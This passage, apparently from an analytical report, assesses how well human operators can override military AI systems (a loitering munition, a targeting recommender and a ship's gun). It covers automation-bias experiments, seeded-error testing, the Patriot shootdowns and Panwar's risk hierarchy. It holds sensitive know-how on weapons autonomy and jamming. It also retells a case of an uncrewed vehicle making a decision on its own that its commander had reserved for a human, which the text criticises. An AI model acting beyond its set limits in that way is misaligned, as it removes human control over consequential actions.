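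The final column shows how much the rating depends on working conditions. With more targets to review in the same shift, B's officer notices one error in ten, and 9.1 of 10 errors get through. The autonomy score stays at 0.2 throughout. Vuletić (2026) argues in *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation* that a commander under time pressure can end up checking that a recommendation followed the correct procedure and stop asking whether it is right, so that intervention becomes "increasingly symbolic". His argument is theoretical and includes no measurements. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar pressure from productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly.

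The table compares the systems per 100 outputs, but they produce outputs at very different rates. B produces 100 in one shift, while a unit might take months to launch 100 munitions. Over ten ordinary shifts, B would pass 64 wrong targets. The formula also omits correct outputs that people stop by mistake, so a rater should record these wrongful rejections as well. The noticing factor is the least reliable of the three, and only tests with seeded errors, which are wrong outputs that testers plant on purpose, can give it a sound basis.

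### Jamming and lost links

A's figure of 0.8 for the link is an average. The link could work throughout four flights in five and fail completely on the fifth, in which case the override probability is 0.3 on the four good flights and zero on the other. The failures are unlikely to be random, because an enemy jams where it expects an attack. It may also put decoys there, so A could make most of its errors where its operator cannot correct them. A separate figure for jammed conditions is therefore more informative than an average.

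Jamming can also slow a link without cutting it, which lowers the third factor. If the picture reaches A's operator three seconds late, only five of the eight seconds remain, and the cancel command may also arrive late.

What the munition does when it loses contact matters as much as how often that happens. In the table, A strikes anyway. Suppose instead that it holds its fire whenever the link is down. Out of 100 intended strikes, 5 are wrong. The link is down in a fifth of cases, so one of those 5 is not carried out. The operator stops 1.2 of the other 4, which leaves 2.8 wrong strikes instead of 3.8. The whole reduction comes from holding fire, because the operator is no better at catching errors.

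But A also abandons a fifth of its correct strikes, and an enemy with a jammer can switch it off at will. Armed forces therefore have a strong reason to want machines that keep operating when they lose contact with their operators. *GURU* (2026) describes trials by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including when communications were offline and GPS was unavailable. Such trials show that aircraft can keep working together during a communications outage, but the commander cannot countermand anything they do until it ends.

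### Several systems per operator

DARPA began those trials from the premise that each military uncrewed aircraft needed at least one operator. Autonomy is attractive in large part because it lets one person take charge of several aircraft, but that person then has less attention to give each one.

Researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many machines one person can handle. *FleetScape* (2026), a design for supervising fleets of drones, explains that fan-out depends on activity time and interaction time. In its simplest form, it is the time a machine can work without attention divided by the time the operator needs to deal with it. If each munition like A showed a target about once every ten minutes and needed the operator for the full eight seconds, fan-out would be about 75.

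That number is far too generous for override. Take just ten munitions, each opening a veto window at a random moment once every ten minutes. The operator is busy for at most 80 seconds in 600, which sounds comfortable. But any given window overlaps another if one of the other nine munitions opens its own within eight seconds before or after, and the chance of that is

1 − (1 − 16/600)⁹ ≈ 0.22

The operator therefore has two targets to judge at once in more than a fifth of cases. Real windows would overlap even more often, because munitions that reach the same column of vehicles will find targets at about the same time. A rater should ask for the maximum number of windows that can be open at once, or for a design that opens them one at a time.

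### Swarms

In a swarm, the operator usually directs the group and leaves the movements of each machine to software. DARPA's OFFSET programme considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. *GURU* reports that one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds in the programme's field studies, though the measured workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold. According to Oregon State University, the commanders chose a "play" for the swarm and made small adjustments, as a quarterback does in American football, rather than driving each vehicle.

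The commanders completed their missions, but that doesn't show they could have caught a mistake by a single robot. A person who picks plays has a reasonable chance of stopping the wrong play but a much smaller chance of stopping one wrong strike within the right play. The two chances should be rated separately. The commander may also be reluctant to recall 100 machines because one of them might be in error, so a swarm needs a way to halt one member or one part of the group.

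Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how well people keep track of a swarm whose size changes. Their 34 participants, recruited online, watched seven-second clips of up to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared partway through each clip, and participants reported its colour and how hard they had worked. Changes of two or four drones between clips had no clear effect on accuracy. When the swarm grew by eight or more drones, accuracy fell below the level for an unchanged swarm of the same size. Large reductions improved accuracy slightly. After small reductions, people tended to report a higher workload than the new size alone would explain.

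This was a simple colour task, and software could report a missing drone automatically, as the researchers acknowledge. Still, the result suggests that an operator's ability to notice an error depends on what has just happened as well as on the current number of machines. If A's operator takes on a second group of munitions in the middle of an attack, a test with a constant number of munitions will probably overestimate the operator's ability to notice errors.

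### Designs that preserve override

Before an operator uses a system, a rater can check it for features that make override easier. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) lists four properties that keep people in authority over a model's outputs. The paper is about commercial AI models in military software and followed the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military use, but the properties apply more widely.

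Outputs should be contestable, so that authorised staff can reject one without breaking the workflow. This affects whether people act on their doubts. If approving a target takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation, a tired officer will approve many doubtful targets. Outputs should also be traceable to the model, version, data and rules that produced them, which helps the officer notice errors. B's officer is more likely to notice that a "weapons store" is a bakery if the screen shows that the source is a two-year-old photograph.

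Wei and Shu also want ambiguous or high-consequence cases to go automatically to a higher level of review. This allows more time and a second opinion, but the software has to detect that a case is ambiguous. A model that misjudges the bakery with high confidence may never trigger a review for ambiguity, so it is safer to base escalation partly on facts that don't depend on the model's confidence, such as a target's distance from homes.

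The last of Wei and Shu's four properties is that an output cannot execute itself. To meet it, A would need an approval button in place of the veto. C could meet it only if a crew member approved each engagement, which might well be too slow to save the ship. B already meets it but still lets through more errors than A or C. Wei and Shu have not tested their conceptual design. B illustrates why a rater should treat the four properties as aids to override and still estimate how often people catch errors.

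Herrmann adds that the controls should let a person watch selected parts of the process, show which interventions are possible, and make it quick to start, end or undo an intervention. The person should also be able to tell when the automation has taken over again, which would matter to a gun crew who had paused C and were no longer sure whether it was live. He also thinks that people should have to intervene only occasionally, and that a system that needs constant correction should be reconfigured or replaced. On that view, B's 10% error rate is a fault to repair in the system, since a more alert officer would not reduce it.

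### Does control lie in planning instead?

Many people who know military practice think the attention to the operator's button is misplaced. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar, argues this using an ordinary bombing mission in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an ICRC blog post that gives her own views. An F-16 pilot has orders to attack a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies within range and presses the release switch when the computer suggests the best moment. The bomb then steers itself by GPS. The pilot will typically never see the target, gathers no intelligence about it and makes no legal assessment.

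The formula above gives this pilot a very low rating, because the chance of noticing that the compound is the wrong building is close to zero. Yet intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander all examined the target before take-off. Ekelhof concludes that control is spread across many people and stages, and that asking whether the operator has enough of it may be the wrong question.

Ekelhof's longer study, *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), draws on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners. It follows NATO's six-phase targeting process, in which political leaders approve broad sets of targets before military planning formally begins. Commanders turn the political aims into tasks, and staff then analyse, check and rank individual targets before anyone chooses a weapon. By her account, intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90% of the work of targeting.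 Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, had already argued that forces could lawfully use weapons without direct human input in many situations if they followed similar steps and people still decided when and how to use the weapons.

Others think a strict override requirement defeats the purpose of autonomy. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* warns that requiring an operator to authorise each attack may give up the advantage of having a machine do what a human does slowly. Hepworth and colleagues find it paradoxical to field autonomous systems and then restrict them so that people keep control. They prefer "meaningful human command", in which a commander sets the purpose and limits of a mission and the machine works out the details, as a trusted subordinate would. This approach reduces dependence on a continuous radio link, which an enemy can disrupt.

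Vuletić treats the authority to override as only one of three dimensions of control. The others are institutional accountability, which means that responsibility matches actual influence over decisions, and interpretive capacity, which is an organisation's ability to question what its software recommends. An army could have excellent controls for cancelling a system's actions and still be weak on the other two dimensions.

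Planning cannot correct an error that appears only after launch. In Ekelhof's example, people chose and checked a particular compound, which could not move. The planners of A's mission approved "vehicles" within an area, and nobody checked the minibus because nobody knew it would be there. Planning can stand in for override fairly well when people have already examined the individual target and little is likely to change before impact. Amoroso and Tamburrini recount in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the British organisation Article 36 has pressed for a legal requirement of human control over individual attacks. Such a requirement would address cases in which planners have approved targets only in general terms.

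Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a story that somewhat supports the opposing view. An uncrewed ground vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander has told it to report back with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7%, the vehicle's message fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander's approval arrives when the detour is already under way. Hepworth and colleagues present this as sound initiative, and for a medical evacuation it probably is. But the commander had picked out this decision as one that needed a human, and the vehicle made it alone because a message failed. If the decision had been whether to strike the minibus, a refusal that arrived this late would have been useless.

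Planning still matters, but it belongs in a different part of the calculation because it changes how many outputs a system produces and how many of them are wrong. Suppose a commander confines A to a stretch of desert with no civilian traffic, and its error rate falls from 5% to 1%. With the same override probability of 0.24, wrong strikes per 100 drop from 3.8 to 0.76. To get that result at the original error rate, the operator would need an override probability of about 0.85, which is hard to imagine with an eight-second window and an unreliable link. A rater should credit the restriction through the error rate and leave the override probability at 0.24, because the operator is no more able to stop a strike on a minibus that strays into the desert.

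## Testing whether operators catch wrong outputs

The earlier calculation assumed that the officer using System B noticed 40% of the wrong recommendations. A rater can't find the actual rate in a design document, even one that specifies human review of every target. To measure it, testers have to insert wrong recommendations deliberately and count how many the operator stops.

### Setting up the test

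For B, testers could start from recordings of an exercise in which they know what every building and vehicle really was. They would build a shift of 100 recommendations, 90 correct and 10 wrong, and have an officer work through it on the actual software. The officer should know that some recommendations may be wrong, as in ordinary use, but not how many. The number of errors has to vary between shifts, and some shifts should contain none, because officers who always saw ten would soon learn to stop looking after the tenth. The test has to stay separate from live targeting, where a planted error that the officer missed could lead to a real attack.

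The workload has to be realistic too. B's officer should get the usual radio calls and interruptions along with the 100 recommendations, and if the unit expects twice as many in a crisis, testers should also run a shift with 200. A's operator gets eight seconds per target, so a correct cancellation after nine seconds counts as a miss. C's crew should sit through long quiet stretches before simulated missiles appear, with a friendly aircraft among them.

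How often errors appear affects how hard people look for them. Putting errors in half the outputs would be convenient, but it would probably make officers more suspicious than they would be of a system that is nearly always right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera for the finding that people made significantly more automation bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A test with too many errors is therefore likely to overstate how well operators would catch them in real use.

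Testers also have to decide which errors to plant. They could invent some, such as a school labelled as a barracks, but a machine's mistakes may not resemble the ones a person would think of. In *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) describe a language model that was asked how a surgeon "who is the boy's father" was related to the boy. The model answered that the surgeon was his mother, which is the answer to a well-known riddle that appeared in many versions in its training data. Few testers would think of planting an error like this, so the best source is the system's own mistakes during development and exercises. CSET recommends that units document AI flaws and user errors, and testers could take errors from those records.

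The unit of counting matters as well. In another of Stadelmann and colleagues' examples, a classifier is right about 95% of individual images, but inspecting one large item takes up to 30 images. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake per item is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.785

A developer could truthfully report a 5% error rate for a system that gets something wrong about most of the items it inspects. For B, testers should count errors per recommended target, since that is what the officer approves.

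The people taking the test should be trained users rather than developers, who know where their software tends to fail and may have seen the test material before. Users will probably check more carefully when they know they are being assessed, so a rater should treat the result as the upper end of what to expect in the field.

### What to record

The main measure is the share of wrong outputs that the operator rejects. If the link works throughout the test, this share is an estimate of the override probability, which is 36% for B under the earlier assumptions.

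An officer who rejected everything would score 100% on this measure, so testers also need to measure the share of correct outputs that the operator wrongly rejects. If B's officer rejects 5% of the 90 correct recommendations, the unit loses an average of 4.5 valid targets per shift. The officer would then make an average of 8.1 rejections, more than half of them mistaken.

The table compares this officer with a more cautious one, who catches 80% of the errors but rejects 30% of the correct recommendations. All the numbers are invented.

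| Per shift of 100 recommendations | Usual officer | Cautious officer | Rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected, of 10 | 3.6 | 8 | 10 |
| Correct recommendations rejected, of 90 | 4.5 | 27 | 90 |
| Wrong targets that go forward | 6.4 | 2 | 0 |
| Valid targets that go forward | 85.5 | 63 | 0 |

The cautious officer stops 4.4 more wrong targets but also 22.5 more valid ones, or about five valid targets for each extra error caught. That may well be a good trade if the valid targets are warehouses that will still be there tomorrow. It would be a terrible trade for C, because each valid target stopped is a missile heading for the ship.

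Wrongly rejecting a correct output can also kill civilians. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement.

The remaining measure is time to decide. Testers should keep the time for every decision, because an average doesn't show which ones came too late. Individual times also show when an officer approved a target too quickly to have looked at the source image, for example in three seconds when the image takes ten to open.

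Rejections are also worth counting separately from non-responses, because ignoring a recommendation has the same effect as rejecting it with B but lets the strike go ahead with A. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* used a simulation in which 32 volunteers guided several aircraft to safety and could accept, reject or ignore an AI teammate's advice.

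### How many errors to seed

Suppose an officer catches all of 30 seeded errors. It would be wrong to conclude that the officer never misses one. If the true miss rate is *p* and each error is an independent trial, the chance of catching all *n* errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an officer catches all 30 errors in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on the officer's miss rate is about 9.5%. An officer who misses nearly one error in ten would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 errors with no misses, 93 with one miss, or 124 with two.

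B makes ten errors a shift, so 59 errors take six shifts. C is harder to test. In the invented figures, only one in 100 of its outputs is wrong, so testers would need about 5,900 simulated engagements to include 59 errors at that rate. They will have to raise the error rate and accept that this may make the crew more alert.

Most operators won't catch every error. If B's officer rejects 22 of 60 wrong recommendations, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 25% to 50%. This shows that the officer misses many errors, but 60 cases are too few to distinguish a 36% catch rate from a 45% one.

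These figures also assume that every error gives fresh information. Six errors shown to the same officer give less than that, because a careless officer is likely to miss several of them. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of errors by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of errors each person sees and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's results. If ten officers see six errors each and the correlation is 0.2, the divisor is 2, and the 60 errors are worth about 30 independent ones. Even a perfect result would then leave an upper bound of about 9.5%. Given the choice, it is better to test more officers than to give the same ones more errors.

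### What experiments have found

Few published experiments come close to this design. The largest, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 members of the public in 2022, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants decided from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had either ten or seven seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most of these rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training, and whether the advice was right.

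Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

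But the curve counts switches to right answers as well as to wrong ones, so it doesn't measure error. Participants also had good reason to take advice, because they could hardly tell the aircraft apart. During practice, without time pressure, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would give 2.5.

In a follow-up study in May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave Horowitz and Kahn's task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of trials, and the civilians in 9.0%. This difference casts doubt on Horowitz and Kahn's argument that the public could stand in for military personnel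 because there was no reason to expect the two groups to do the task differently.

Those percentages are shares of all trials with an algorithm, including those in which it was right. The more useful figures for a rater come from a statistical model that Kahn and colleagues restricted to cases of wrong advice. The estimated chance of following that advice was 8.3% for cadets (95% interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%).

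Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate wrongful rejection, because advice counted as followed only if the participant switched to it. Five easy rounds for each of 236 cadets, with an algorithm in four-ninths of them, make about 524 trials. Kahn and colleagues report 516, so they are very unlikely to have left out the rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who started with the right answer and kept it therefore seems to count as having rejected correct advice.

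The evidence for the gap on wrong advice is stronger, but the cause of the gap is unclear. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians, and 72% of the cadets were men. The gap remains after the model adjusts for practice score, gender, age, AI background and attitudes to AI. The model can't adjust for the kind of person who chooses a military academy, or for the three years between the surveys, when chatbots became familiar.

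The task also differs from operating A. Participants gave an answer and then confirmed or changed it, so the experiment could not measure failures to act, such as letting A's veto window run out.

People deferred far more often in the two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The first had 135 students and the second 423 people online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed half the time, at random.

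When the robot disagreed, students reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases and online participants in 67.3%. Accuracy in those cases fell from an initial 72.1% to 53.8% among the students and from 65.0% to 41.3% online, where it was below the 50% expected from a coin toss. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs.

Part of the difference from the cadets must come from how the two teams counted, since Holbrook and colleagues looked only at disagreements, but the gap is far too wide for that to be the main reason. In the easy aircraft rounds, participants could look at the wings again. In the drone task, the symbol had disappeared, and Holbrook and colleagues had adjusted the difficulty to make participants unsure of their memory. They say that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. A tester should therefore record,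 for every seeded error, whether the evidence on the screen was enough to expose it. B's officer needs to look harder if the source image would have revealed the missed errors, but more vigilance won't help if the image could not have revealed them.

Participants in both of Holbrook and colleagues' experiments were less willing to change an identification from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian". An operator might similarly resist wrong advice to attack more than wrong advice to hold fire, so testers should report results for the two kinds of wrong advice separately.

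People's descriptions of their own behaviour are weaker evidence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical military decisions, none of the participants with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and several said they did not trust a computer's morals. People may feel more entitled to their own view on a moral dilemma than on a blurred image. But they may also defer to a machine without noticing, which a test with seeded errors would detect and a questionnaire would not.

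Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, so there is little to compare them with. The advice in the aircraft and drone experiments was also scripted and came without the fluent justifications a language model can produce, so these experiments can't show how much harder such justifications make it to catch an error.

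### The Patriot shootdowns

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. An RAF Board of Inquiry worked out what the Patriot's operators had seen, and the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises its findings.

The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming directly towards them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

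Several checks that might have exposed the error had already failed. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked a wide picture of the airspace. The programmers had also based the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile on missiles from around the world rather than on those Iraq was known to have, which made the criteria so broad that a Tornado starting its descent met them.

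The board thought the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, so waiting would probably have saved it. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew's training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

U.S. Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules. An assessor who checked only whether operators followed procedure would therefore have passed this crew, but in a seeded-error test the decision to fire would have counted as a failure to catch the error.

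A Patriot also shot down a U.S. Navy jet in the same campaign and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that Central Command again saw no grounds for disciplinary action. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site.

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed all three. It described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack. The crews instead faced nine enemy ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. They engaged all nine missiles and fired on two friendly aircraft. That is only about one flight in 20,000, but two of the eleven targets they fired on were friendly. Crews who had practised mainly on real threats had little reason to expect such a high proportion of friendly targets.

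The senior RAF commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that every aircraft check its identification equipment with a control authority after take-off. He also wanted a cockpit warning for every way the Tornado's equipment could fail. The Ministry of Defence was carrying out the recommendations in May 2004. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control over Patriot, with new software, displays and training to support it.

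Patriot's problems with operator control and training proved hard to fix. Army researchers had concluded that the system's main human shortfall was a loss of effective control. Effective control meant that operators, not the automated system, should make the final decision to shoot. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* recounts that the researchers also wanted the Army to re-examine how much expertise a Patriot crew needs. In 2013 DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, still found the training inadequate to prepare operators for complex engagements. John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote in a 2017 paper for CNAS, a Washington think tank, that the human aspects of automation are often the most difficult to resolve.

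Crews still mistake friendly aircraft for threats. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the strike group had made its first attack on Houthi targets in Yemen hours earlier, and that the Houthis had responded sooner than expected with a volley of drones and anti-ship missiles. A test for C should include friendly aircraft returning just after a wave of real threats.

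### Do the remedies work?

The cadets' results are encouraging for training, the usual answer to automation bias, but they do not show that it works. Kahn and colleagues did not train anyone or compare trained cadets with untrained ones, and they leave open what caused the cadets' advantage. In their model, AI background had no significant effect once they accounted for which group a person belonged to. In the nine-country survey, people with a little AI background switched to the algorithm's answer more often than people with almost none. A short introductory course on AI could therefore increase deference, at least if no further training follows.

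The content of training matters more than whether operators receive any. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were fully trained, and that training had taught them to trust the system. The cadets switched answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in training. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. It would be in ordinary life, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. How safe it is for officers to rely on such assurances depends on how accurate the assurances are. Practice on false alarms, with feedback on the ones they missed, seems likely to help B's officers more than general lessons about AI, though none of these experiments tested it.

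Explanations have a mixed record. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or take a lot of effort to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The language model that got the surgeon riddle wrong also produced an explanation, that the riddle relies on the assumption that surgeons are male. That explanation fits the usual riddle, so it could easily persuade someone who hadn't reread the question. This is another reason to show B's officer the source photograph as well as a written justification.

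Making the machine less humanlike makes little difference to how often people defer to it. When Holbrook and colleagues replaced their humanlike robot with a plain device that gave its opinion in a text box, participants still reversed 65.1% of the identifications it disagreed with, compared with 67.9% for the humanlike version.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's recommendation, or showing it only on request. Measures like these reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. Holbrook and colleagues didn't test them against an alternative in their own experiments, but they did make all participants commit to an answer before the robot spoke, which is a mild version of the same idea. Most participants still changed their answers when the robot disagreed, so answering first clearly wasn't enough. It is impossible to say whether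 it helped at all without a group that heard the robot first.

A delay is most useful when new information arrives during it. The Tornado's flight path was about to change, so the screen would probably have been correct a few seconds later. B's officer may learn nothing new by waiting thirty seconds in front of the same photograph, and the pauses would add up to 50 minutes over a shift with 100 recommendations. C leaves no time for a pause, and neither does A unless its designers lengthen the veto window.

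A unit considering one of these remedies can run the seeded-error test with and without it. Testers need about 97 seeded errors in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 40% to 60% of errors caught, at the usual 5% significance level. At ten errors a shift, that takes roughly 20 shifts in all, and more if the same few officers work most of the shifts.

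## Five-level risk hierarchies

A risk hierarchy sorts systems into broad classes and gives each class a level. Officials can use one when they have to judge a weapon before a seeded-error test is possible. Ravi Panwar, the retired Indian lieutenant general whose types of target description shaped the autonomy scores above, published a detailed hierarchy in 2024 in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*. It resembles the European Union's AI Act, which ranks AI systems by risk but excludes military ones.

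Panwar considers the risks that using a system in armed conflict will break the law of war and that the system will perform unreliably. He leaves out terrorism, cyber weapons and clashes short of war. He assumes that armed forces intend to use their weapons lawfully, so his levels reflect possible harm from malfunctions and unpredictable behaviour, not from deliberate misuse.

### From 108 combinations to twelve classes

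Panwar first defines the risk levels, then groups military systems into classes, assigns each class to a level and attaches safeguards to each level. He bases the levels on the harm a failure could cause rather than the technology the systems use, so a neural network doesn't in itself raise a weapon's risk level.

He uses five parameters to form the classes of weapon:

| Parameter | Possible values |
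|---|---|
| Organisation | Single platform, network or swarm |
| Autonomy | Semi-autonomous, fully autonomous or learning in use |
| Type of target | Non-lethal (equipment only), lethal or seeking out people |
| Role | Purely defensive or offensive |
| Destructive power | Non-nuclear or nuclear |

"Organisation" refers to the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a military term for the cycle from sensing to shooting. A tank completes this cycle by itself, whereas a networked weapon may have its sensors, command post and launchers in different places. Panwar sees a different danger in each arrangement, because a lone mobile weapon is hard to control, a large network is complex, and a swarm's collective behaviour is hard to predict.

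"Learning in use" covers only weapons that keep learning how to select or engage targets after testing and deployment. It excludes weapons that receive periodic software updates after fresh tests.

The parameters allow 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations, but Panwar needs fewer classes because one parameter often outweighs the rest. Fully autonomous weapons are high-risk by default. They are medium-risk if their role is purely defensive, and their risk is unacceptable if they carry nuclear warheads, are designed to seek out people, or learn while in use. Semi-autonomous weapons are medium-risk, or high-risk if they are nuclear. Armed swarms are also high-risk. These rules produce ten classes of weapon, and Panwar adds two classes of decision support.

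| Level | Classes | Safeguards Panwar suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unacceptable | Fully autonomous nuclear weapons; weapons that learn in use; fully autonomous weapons that seek out people | No development |
| 2. High | Semi-autonomous nuclear weapons; armed swarms; fully autonomous weapons on a single platform; decision nodes of fully autonomous networked weapons | Strict measures at every stage of the system's life |
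| 3. Medium | Sensors and shooters of fully autonomous networked weapons; purely defensive fully autonomous weapons; other semi-autonomous weapons | Rigorous testing against performance standards |
| 4. Trust requirements | Critical decision support, such as software that suggests attack options | Explainable outputs; training for commanders |
| 5. Negligible | Other decision support, such as logistics and maintenance software | Voluntary codes of conduct |

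Networked weapons appear at two levels because armed forces may buy their parts separately. The decision to fire is made at the decision node, so Panwar rates that node as high-risk and the sensors and shooters as medium-risk.

He outlines the safeguards but leaves the details to later work. He rejects a single strict set of rules for all systems, arguing that it would delay low-risk systems and leave less effort for dangerous ones.

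Panwar wants a ban on everything at level 1, but he acknowledges objections to each entry: some people regard an autonomous nuclear arsenal as the ultimate deterrent, all weapons are somewhat unpredictable, and armies have always built weapons to kill people. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues argue that a highly unpredictable weapon might be acceptable under certain conditions if its actual impact were negligible. Panwar's rule has no such exception, so a weapon that learns in use would still be at level 1 even if it could only disable small drones over an empty sea.

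### Where the three systems fall

System A, the loitering munition, is high-risk because it is a fully autonomous, offensive weapon on a single platform, and its strikes can kill people in the vehicles it hits. Panwar gives the same rating to the Kargu-2, a Turkish armed drone that, according to a UN report, hunted down fighters in Libya in 2020. He adds that the Kargu-2 would be rated unacceptable (level 1) if disputed reports that it can recognise faces and pursue particular people were true. System A would also move to level 1 if someone reprogrammed it to look for people instead of vehicles.

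System C, the ship's gun, is medium-risk because it is purely defensive. Panwar puts Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system, in the same class. System B, which recommends targets, is critical decision support and belongs at level 4.

C's level is lower because Panwar thinks that defensive fire is unlikely to break the rule of proportionality and that it mostly takes place over a country's own territory, where he expects little unintended harm to civilians. Neither claim has much bearing on the risk that C will mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, notes that close-in guns of this kind also destroy friendly targets that match their preset criteria. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly jets in 2003 were also on defensive duty. Since battlefield reliability is one of Panwar's two concerns, a defensive role seems a weak reason to lower a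 weapon's level without evidence about how often it errs. C errs rarely in the invented figures, but other defensive guns may err more often.

### Why a veto earns no credit

Panwar counts human-on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because supervision is hard in fast combat. Only weapons that need a person in the loop count as semi-autonomous, so a chance to intervene doesn't lower a weapon's level.

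This view is reasonable for the fastest weapons. *Warfare* (2026), an overview of lethal autonomous weapons, observes that Iron Dome and the U.S. Navy's Phalanx gun may allow human control, but that a person's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine". The American directive also counts supervised weapons as autonomous, but Schraagen points out that it does so because they select targets on their own.

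The American reason holds however good the override is, but Panwar's depends on how well supervision works. C's crew have seconds to react, while the operator of a slower munition with a good link and a stationary target might have minutes. Sources also use different labels. *Warfare* calls on-the-loop systems semi-autonomous, and a rater who applied that label in Panwar's hierarchy would move A from high to medium even though the munition was the same.

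The table compares five versions of A to show what the hierarchy misses. It uses the earlier invented figures for A, including an error rate of 5%. For the two-minute veto, it assumes that the link works 95% of the time, that the operator notices 90% of errors when the link is working, and that 95% of the resulting interventions succeed. For the versions that need approval, it assumes that the link still works 80% of the time, that A does not strike if the link is lost, and that an operator who notices an error always withholds approval.

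| Version of A | Panwar's level | Wrong strikes per 100 intended |
|---|---|---|
| No veto | High | 5.0 |
| Eight-second veto | High | 3.8 |
| Two-minute veto, better link | High | 0.9 |
| Approval needed, operator notices 50% of errors | Medium | 2.0 |
| Approval needed, operator notices 10% of errors | Medium | 3.6 |

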